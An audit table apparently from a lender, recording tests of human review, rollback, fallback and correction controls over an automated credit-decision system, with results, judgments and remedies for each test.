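Before the audit, the lender set a minimum catch rate of 75% for planted errors and a maximum error rate of 1% for automatic decisions. It also set a time limit of three working days for the drill on contacting people and one working day for every other drill.

| Test | Result | Judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the procedures and permissions | Every control has an owner, but the credit manager has no deputy | The controls exist, with one gap | Appoint a deputy with the same powers |
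| Compare a quarter's overrides with the letters | Reviewers overrode 8% of the recommendations they saw, and every letter matched | Reviewers use the control, but this does not show how well | Judge quality from the next three tests |
| Time a week's 1,750 reviews | 210 took under 90 seconds | Reviewers probably skipped documents | Reread those files and ask reviewers what got in the way |
| Plant 50 errors | Reviewers caught 40, but only seven of 15 weak applicants with good scores | Good on factual errors, but 75% overall not yet proven | Train reviewers on the missed files and plant 250 more |
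| Decide 300 reviewed files again | Reviewers fixed 21 errors and added four | Review improves outcomes | Keep it, and discuss the ten missed errors |
| Sample 299 automatic decisions | Five were wrong | Not shown to meet the 1% limit | Hire a sixth reviewer, refer more files and sample again |
| Trace a refusal | Three hours, with the lead data scientist's permission. Nobody could find the old threshold | Partial pass | Store the threshold with each decision |
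| Correct a record | 20 minutes to change the income, then nine days for a new decision, with the operations manager's permission | The control exists but is too slow | Put corrected applications at the front of the queue |
| Change the threshold | Ten minutes of work after two days' wait for the credit manager | Fail | Let the new deputy approve it |
| Roll back | 12 minutes, on the on-call data scientist's own authority. 38 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong because the new threshold stayed in place | Fast but unsafe | Restore the model and its settings together |
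| Run the fallback | Four department heads had to release staff. Six of the ten extra people came, and 230 of 2,000 applications were undecided | Fail | Agree the release of staff in advance and limit new applications |
| Contact affected people | Four days, including two for the compliance officer's approval. 16 of 200 addresses were out of date | Fail | Approve a standard letter now and check addresses every year |
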